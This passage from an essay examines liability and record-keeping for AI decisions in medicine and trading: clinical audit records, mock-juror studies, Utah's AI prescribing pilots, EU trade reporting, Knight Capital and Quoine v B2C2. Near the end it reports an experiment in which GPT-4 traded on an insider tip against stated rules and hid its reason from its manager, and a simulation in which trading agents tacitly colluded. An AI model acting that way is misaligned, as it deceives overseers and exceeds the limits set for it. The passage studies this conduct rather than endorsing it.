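Wei and colleagues expect more liability to move to manufacturers as software makes more decisions without supervision. If the hospital in the dosing example let the agent order doses directly, no clinician would have approved the dose, and a harmed patient would have to sue a developer or the hospital itself.

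Even when clinicians have the final say, their independence depends on the order in which they and the software work. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research in which people judged most independently when the software read the scan after they did. They were less likely to depart from the software's result when it read first or filtered out scans it classified as normal. Radiologists have only nominal control over filtered scans they never see.

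### What a clinical record can capture

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need to know what the AI reported, which version was running, and when the clinician saw the result. They also need the clinician's opinion before and after seeing it, and the reason for any override.

Hospital systems can store much of this in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a set of data formats from the standards organisation HL7. Two of its record types are relevant:

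- **Provenance** records who or what created or changed a piece of data, when, on whose behalf and from which sources. It draws on the W3C's PROV model.
- **AuditEvent** records an action in the system, such as opening, changing or deleting a file.

Both can name a device as the actor, and a device can be a piece of software with a version number. Suppose a radiologist examines a brain scan for bleeding before and after seeing an AI result:

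| Time | Event | Actor | Record type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | First opinion: no bleed | Radiologist | Provenance |
| 10:02 | AI result: possible bleed | AI software, version 4.1 | Provenance |
| 10:03 | Opens the AI result | Radiologist | AuditEvent |
| 10:06 | Final report: no bleed | Radiologist | Provenance, with the AI result as a source |

A program can confirm that the radiologist recorded an opinion before opening the AI result, if the two systems' clocks agree. It can also flag the override, because the final report contradicts the AI result. It cannot determine whether the radiologist looked carefully the second time. Neither format has a dedicated field for why a clinician rejected the advice, so the radiologist would have to put the reason in the report. Provenance can include a digital signature but does not require one.

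Figures on how many hospitals use these formats to record AI output are hard to find. In the United States, certified record software must be able to share which organisation wrote an entry and when, but a hospital can meet that requirement without recording that an AI system contributed. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the scans, which suggests that others do not.

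### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Few real judgments show how courts would use such records. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that there are not enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, so there may be more disputes than judgments. AJMC writes that physicians are often held responsible in AI-related malpractice cases, but it does not name a case.

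Researchers have therefore used invented cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 American adults for a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was being sued. They then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

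The researchers varied what the participants learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage in each group who answered no, and so sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
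| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, participants judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI than when no AI was used. They were not clearly more lenient when the radiologist agreed with a mistaken AI, unless they also learned that the AI rarely missed anything. When they learned that half the AI's alarms were false, they no longer judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with it.

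The error rates made less difference in the cancer case. Each group had only about 136 people, so the drops of 5.6 and 7.1 points could easily be due to chance. Bernstein suggests that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025), but the study did not test that explanation directly.

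Bernstein and colleagues' second study tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. It appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026 (preprint: *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

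Participants read one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading figure is close to the figure for a radiologist who used no AI.

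Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or just for looking twice. A third version, with two readings after the AI result, could have distinguished between these explanations. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. Reading every scan twice takes time, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026).

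### A chemotherapy dose in two countries

American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing experts from both sides, while German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues gave both kinds of decision-maker the same invented case, recruiting participants in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 2,808 people: 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

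The case involved Ella, an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system. The system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard chemotherapy dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants learned that the doctor's decision had harmed Ella. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

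Rejecting advice to give the standard dose meant giving a nonstandard one, and vice versa. Arranging the average ratings by the dose Ella received therefore helps separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the AI:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
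| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The figure of about 6.1 comes from the reported differences between groups, because the paper misprints the average.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were statistically equivalent. They conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily deter doctors from following unusual AI advice.

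The study's definition of "equivalent" allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the American adults. This margin is wider than the 0.71-point difference the study found for standard advice. The estimates for the general public were much closer than that, but among the physicians the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.67 points in favour of accepting.

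Among American adults, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among the German physicians, it added the most, about 0.8 points, when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose. The German result matters because physicians like these advise German courts, although Tacconelli and colleagues caution that their sample may have less specialist and courtroom experience than court experts do.

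Nearly all the averages were above 4.7, so participants generally found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. The experiment did not measure whether participants thought the doctor should pay. The analysis excludes about 43% of the people who took part because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

### When disagreement is on record

Together, the experiments suggest that a record of disagreement can count against a clinician even when disagreeing was sensible. Suppose an AI system raises 100 alarms, half of them false, and a radiologist rejects 50, 46 of them correctly. Rejecting them was a good policy, but only the four patients whose alarms were wrongly rejected have a reason to sue, so any jury will see a case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong.

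Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show how this could affect clinicians' choices. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, and *s* the share of liability the clinician bears if both are wrong. A clinician who wrongly disagrees bears all of it. Agreeing carries less expected liability if

p > s/(1 + s).

If *s* is 1/2, agreeing is legally safer for the clinician whenever the AI is more than one-third likely to be right. Suppose the claim would be €100,000 and the clinician thinks the AI has a 40% chance of being right. The expected cost is €30,000 for agreeing (0.6 × €50,000) and €40,000 for disagreeing (0.4 × €100,000), so agreeing is safer even though the clinician thinks the advice is probably wrong.

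The model gives both kinds of mistake equal weight and assumes that nobody sues a clinician who was right. The mock-juror results support only part of the model, since agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect the radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' first study. Following a false alarm can also lead to unnecessary scans and anxiety for the patient. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that patients and the health system bear the cost when radiologists are afraid to disagree with the AI.

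Wei and colleagues want AI systems to explain their conclusions, so that clinicians can review them as they would a colleague's diagnosis. Reliable explanations could make bad advice easier to reject. Explanations could also make a wrong rejection look worse, because the clinician would have ignored the reasons as well as the warning. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Aldhafeeri (2025) reviewed 38 articles and found that the heatmaps some chest-scan systems produce are hard for radiologists to use when justifying a decision.

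If a hospital deleted AI results once the radiologist had signed the report, it would protect a radiologist who ignored a good warning but hurt one who was misled by a bad result or had learned to expect false alarms. It would also deprive patients of evidence and make it harder to notice that an update had made the software worse.

It seems better to keep the results and add the clinician's first opinion, the reason for the override and the software's error rates, so that readers can understand a disagreement. In the example above, the hospital could also show that 46 of the radiologist's 50 rejections were correct, if the judge considered other patients' cases relevant. Reasons chosen from a menu would be of little use, since busy clinicians would probably pick the quickest option.

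It is uncertain whether this would change real verdicts. The participants read short descriptions and answered alone, but jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023 as people have become more used to AI.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe without a clinician's approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for a company that follows an agreed safety plan. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. By October there were three more pilots, run by Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

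Doctronic's patients verify their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. Legion's AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions and must hand off any case with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

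Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Its physician review becomes lighter in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. Doctronic's stages are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

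| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI issues the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Only the first stage lets a physician stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The early stages may also include too few patients to reveal rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's AI wrongly renews 1 prescription in 1,000, each patient has one renewal, and physicians recognise every error. There is a 78% chance that the AI makes no errors in the first 250 renewals, and a 29% chance that it makes none in the first 1,250. If the AI then handles 10,000 renewals a month, about 10 will be wrong, and a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them.

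The AI has no medical licence, so Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat its prescription renewals as unlawful practice. A human prescriber's name still appears on each renewal. The division also agreed not to discipline prescribers who are only named and have no direct contact with the patient. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since the named human has little control but is protected from losing their licence. The protection might not cover a physician who reviews a renewal carelessly, because that physician is doing more than being named.

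Pharmacists do not get this protection. Doctronic describes them as an extra layer of oversight, because it labels the AI's renewals and pharmacists can send any of them to a physician. A pharmacist who fills a bad renewal could therefore share the blame.

Liability is separate from licensing. Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and patients keep their legal remedies if the AI harms them. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The makers of coding agents, by contrast, use their terms to make users responsible for checking the output.

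These clauses make clear whom to sue but not what the patient must prove. A court could compare the AI's decision with that of a reasonable physician, ask whether the software was defective, or examine how carefully the company tested it. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

The pilots have also caused a dispute about who should have approved them. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the state had not consulted the board about Doctronic. They warned that patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

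The state refused, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a physician was still checking every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it has little bearing on the later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly warned in May that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the time of the dispute, although outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

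Doctronic must give the state monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, report complaints and any harm it learns of, and list any lawsuits at the end of the pilot. It also promises in its safety plan to log every decision point for later review. However, the agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient harmed by a bad renewal might therefore need a court order to see the log of that decision.

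## Responsibility in trading

Utah negotiated with individual companies over what their prescribing systems would record. Financial regulators require every firm to use one format, because they must compare trades across firms to find manipulation. Trades suit a standard format, since each has a price, a quantity and a time. In the EU, the format also has a field for the person or program that made the trading decision.

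### The European transaction report

Investment firms in the EU must report each trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which regulators call RTS 22, lists 65 fields for these reports. Two of them identify decision-makers within the firm:

- **Field 57** identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell a particular investment. It applies only if the firm made that decision for itself or had a client's permission to decide.
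- **Field 59** identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange.

A person's code combines their nationality with a national identifier. The firm makes up the code for an algorithm, but it can never use the same code for another algorithm or trading strategy.

Each field has room for one name. If several people made the investment decision, or a person and an algorithm both worked on the execution, the firm enters the one with primary responsibility under criteria it set in advance. The report therefore cannot show that a decision was shared.

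Suppose Anna Weber, a German trader born on 14 March 1985, decides that her firm should buy 10,000 shares with its own money. An algorithm splits the purchase into smaller orders and chooses when to send them. The report on one of the resulting trades might include:

| Field | Content | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report status | NEWT (new) |
| 28 | Date and time | 2026-11-12T09:30:05.123456Z |
| 29 | Trading capacity | DEAL (own account) |
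| 30 | Quantity | 400 |
| 33 | Price | 25.4 |
| 34 | Currency | EUR |
| 57 | Investment decision | DE19850314ANNA#WEBER |
| 58 | Country of the branch supervising that person | DE |
| 59 | Execution | SLICER07 |
| 60 | Country of the branch supervising that person | (empty) |

For Germans, the identifier consists of the date of birth and the first five letters of each name. The "#" pads "Anna" to five characters.

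A program could detect many errors in such a report:

- **Field 57 is empty.** A firm that trades on its own account has made an investment decision. According to guidance on Better Regulation, the only exception is when another firm passed on the order, in which case the report uses that firm's information.
- **The "#" is missing.** Weber's identifier would then be one character too short.
- **Field 60 contains a country.** This field does not apply when an algorithm executed the trade.
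- **The code in field 59 is unknown.** The program can compare it with the firm's list of algorithms.
- **A trade has no report.** The regulation requires firms to compare their reports with their own trading records.

None of these checks would catch the error if a colleague had chosen the shares and the firm had entered Weber's name by mistake. Field 57, like a clinician's approval in a hospital log, also would not show how much thought Weber gave the decision or whether an AI model had recommended the shares.

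### Orders and clocks

Transaction reports leave out orders that never led to a trade, and these orders can be the most important evidence of manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that they plan to cancel, to make other traders expect the price to move. Another EU regulation, 2017/580, therefore requires exchanges to record orders, including changes and cancellations. These records also identify the person or algorithm that made each decision.

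Investigators need different firms' clocks to agree so that they can put the firms' events in order. The EU clock rules that took effect in 2018 required firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time for high-frequency trading, within a millisecond for most other electronic trading, and within a second for trades agreed by voice. If two firms' clocks can each be wrong by a millisecond, a program cannot determine which firm's event came first unless the timestamps are more than two milliseconds apart.

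### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States collects records of orders and trades in shares and options in one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Its main strength is following an order from firm to firm. A broker may pass an order to a second firm, which splits it among several exchanges. Each firm and exchange gives the order a different number. The database links these numbers in a chain and assigns one identifier to the whole order.

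The Consolidated Audit Trail recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. In 2016, the SEC had estimated that running the trail would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. In 2025, an appeals court struck down the way the trail was funded, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025).

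The SEC has since made several changes:

- **September 2025:** it relaxed the deadlines for linking orders, along with some storage requirements.
- **January 2026:** it stopped the collection of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, and ordered the deletion of those already in the database.
- **March 2026:** it ended the daily delivery of provisional links between orders, which regulators now receive only if the SEC asks for them. The final links arrive five days after the trade. The exchanges may also delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan* (2026).

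Removing personal details protects investors if someone steals the data, and the SEC can still ask a broker to identify who placed an order. Deleting old data could harm investigations more, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty and the records of an order could be gone before then.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail database itself with money from Congress, with comments due by 25 January 2027. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would still have to submit substantially the same information. According to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026), most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of standard time, or within one second if firms use them only for manual orders. If two firms' clocks could each be off by 50 milliseconds,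 investigators could not reliably tell which firm acted first when their actions were less than a tenth of a second apart, which is a long time for a trading algorithm.

### Who answers for the algorithm?

RTS 22 justifies field 57 by stating that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". The code in the report helps a regulator find the program, but other rules determine which party is responsible for it.

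The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, sets binding controls for firms that use trading algorithms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how supervisors should apply them in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing itself is not binding. Under it, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. The answer is more complicated when several firms handle an order:

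| Arrangement | Who must ensure compliance |
|---|---|
| A firm buys or rents an algorithm | The firm using it |
| One firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them | The executing firm, and also the first if it engages in algorithmic trading |
| A company outside the EU, without EU authorisation, supplies the algorithm | The EU firm |
| A client trades through a firm's direct connection to an exchange | The firm providing the connection, and also the client if it is an authorised investment firm |

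This settles whom the regulator pursues. It does not prevent the firm from suing a supplier whose faulty algorithm caused a loss.

A firm may be responsible for software it cannot inspect or change. ESMA (2022) acknowledged this problem and allowed firms to meet some technical requirements through contracts with their suppliers. The 2026 briefing adds that a firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. That lets the firm stop the harm, though it may still be unable to find the fault beforehand.

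A firm that requires a trader to authorise orders is still subject to these rules. ESMA considers it to be engaged in algorithmic trading if an algorithm chose any part of the order, such as its price, timing or size. This does not apply if an algorithm only tells a trader about an opportunity and no algorithm executes the trade. In the dosing example, the same approach would keep the hospital responsible for controlling the AI agent even though two clinicians approved the dose.

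A firm must test an algorithm again after a material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Examples include new rules for setting prices, a different data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component. The firm must approve each material change and record when it happened.

Small changes can add up to a material one. Suppose a model adjusts itself every night and its typical order grows by 1% each time. No single adjustment looks important, but the typical order doubles in 70 nights. A program that checks for material changes should compare each version with the last one the firm tested, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss this growth.

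The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading systems as high-risk, and ESMA relies mainly on existing trading rules instead. Firms should cover AI in their annual self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA also reports that some firms use AI to generate signals on which conventional algorithms then trade, often with no human intervention. Limits on orders should account for the risks from those signals.

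### The American market access rule

In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It ended the practice of letting clients send orders to an exchange under a broker's name without passing through the broker's controls. Any broker with access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block:

- orders that would exceed a credit limit for the customer or a capital limit for the broker
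- orders with an apparently mistaken price or size, and apparent duplicates
- orders that break rules the broker must satisfy before sending them

With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The broker chooses most of the limits, and a $10 billion limit for a customer who normally trades $1 million would rarely block anything. The rule therefore requires controls to be "reasonably designed".

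### Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced the market access rule against Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms. Its order of October 2013 describes how a series of mistakes led to the loss:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code in its router, the program that sent orders to exchanges.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
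3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. To activate it, Knight reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth, and no written procedure required a check.
5. On the morning of 1 August, before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
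6. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders because it could not tell that the customers' orders were already complete.
7. Staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers then ran Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

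The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders just before it sent them to the exchange. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the account's positions reached about $6.65 billion. Knight also lacked adequate procedures for installing code and responding to emergencies, and its chief executive's certification did not meet the rule's requirements. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

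The technician's omission, the reused signal and the untested change from 2005 were each a but-for cause of the loss, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. The SEC charged the company and not the technician, so it avoided making the person closest to the mistake a moral crumple zone. This seems fair, because a firm's systems should not allow one forgotten server to bankrupt it.

A simple check could have prevented most of the loss. ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to a customer's whole order as well as to the smaller orders an algorithm creates from it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the check would have blocked the first small order that took the total above 1,000.

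A European transaction report would have been less useful. Knight believed all eight servers were running the new software, so it might have entered the new algorithm's identifier in field 59 for trades the old one made. To detect the error, a program would have to compare a fingerprint of each server's software with that of the approved version.

### Quoine v. B2C2

In the Singapore case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, the trading algorithm worked as its programmer intended, and the dispute was about whether the contracts it made were valid. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used the algorithm to trade on it. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed a fallback price in case the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal one. The fallback price was 10 bitcoins per ether, while the market price was about 0.04.

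In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some login details, so its program for placing orders stopped working properly and few orders remained on its exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and bought ether on their behalf. B2C2's algorithm sold them about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, when the market price for that amount was about 12 bitcoins.

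Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew they were mistaken. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

In February 2020, a majority of four judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the programs had no knowledge of their own. The majority asked whether Boonen had realised that the fallback price would apply only if the other side was mistaken, and had tried to take advantage of this. It found that he had not, and that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in unusual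 conditions. The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. In his view, anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Quoine was entitled to reverse the trades.

The majority's test makes it easier to rely on a completed trade, but it can benefit a programmer who never considered how an extreme price might arise. Mance's test handles absurd prices better but creates uncertainty about less extreme ones. The two tests also require different evidence. A program can compare each price with the market and flag absurd ones, which would provide much of the evidence needed under Mance's test. Under the majority's test, a court needs design notes, messages or testimony showing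 what the programmer had in mind.

### When nobody intended the manipulation

Some trading offences also depend on a person's state of mind. American law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. In 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, who had hired a programmer to build a spoofing algorithm. Order records showed that on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

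A learning agent could discover the same strategy just by trying to make a profit. Its order records might look like Coscia's, but no one would have told a programmer to build a decoy. The approach in *Quoine* would help only partly, because the people who trained the agent might not have foreseen what it would learn. However, the majority considered what Boonen knew up to the time of the contract, not only what he knew when he wrote the program. By the same reasoning, a firm that saw the 0.08% figure and let its agent continue could not rely on its initial ignorance.

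Collusion is harder to deal with, because American competition law generally requires an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several agents learned to trade by trial and error. The agents earned more than they would have in competition, although they did not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. This happened in two ways:

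- **Punishment:** the agents traded cautiously to keep prices favourable. If the price suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, the others did so too, which made cheating unprofitable.
- **Shared learning errors:** an agent that lost money through bad luck when trading aggressively tended to abandon the strategy for good. The agents learned in similar ways, so they all became too cautious.

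To tell these apart, investigators could make one agent trade aggressively in a replay and see whether the others retaliate. Neither result would establish an agreement. The experiment used simple agents in an artificial market, so it shows that such collusion is possible, not that it is common on real exchanges.

Agents built on language models may leave written reasoning that looks more like evidence of intent. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed an imaginary share portfolio and received an insider tip. It often traded on the tip, although it had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. Its written reasoning could help show why the trade happened, but not that anyone at the firm wanted it.

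One solution is to define the offence by its effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about a price. Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving intent, though serious criminal cases generally require that proof. An effects-based rule closes much of the gap but could also catch a firm that took every reasonable precaution. Another solution is to hold the firm responsible for poor supervision. The regulator would then have to prove that the firm failed to test its agent, set sensible limits or respond to warning signs.

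Regulators' recent statements mostly favour supervision. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and make decisions that are hard to trace. A firm that gives an agent market access without limits or monitoring after these warnings would struggle to argue that any resulting manipulation was unforeseeable.
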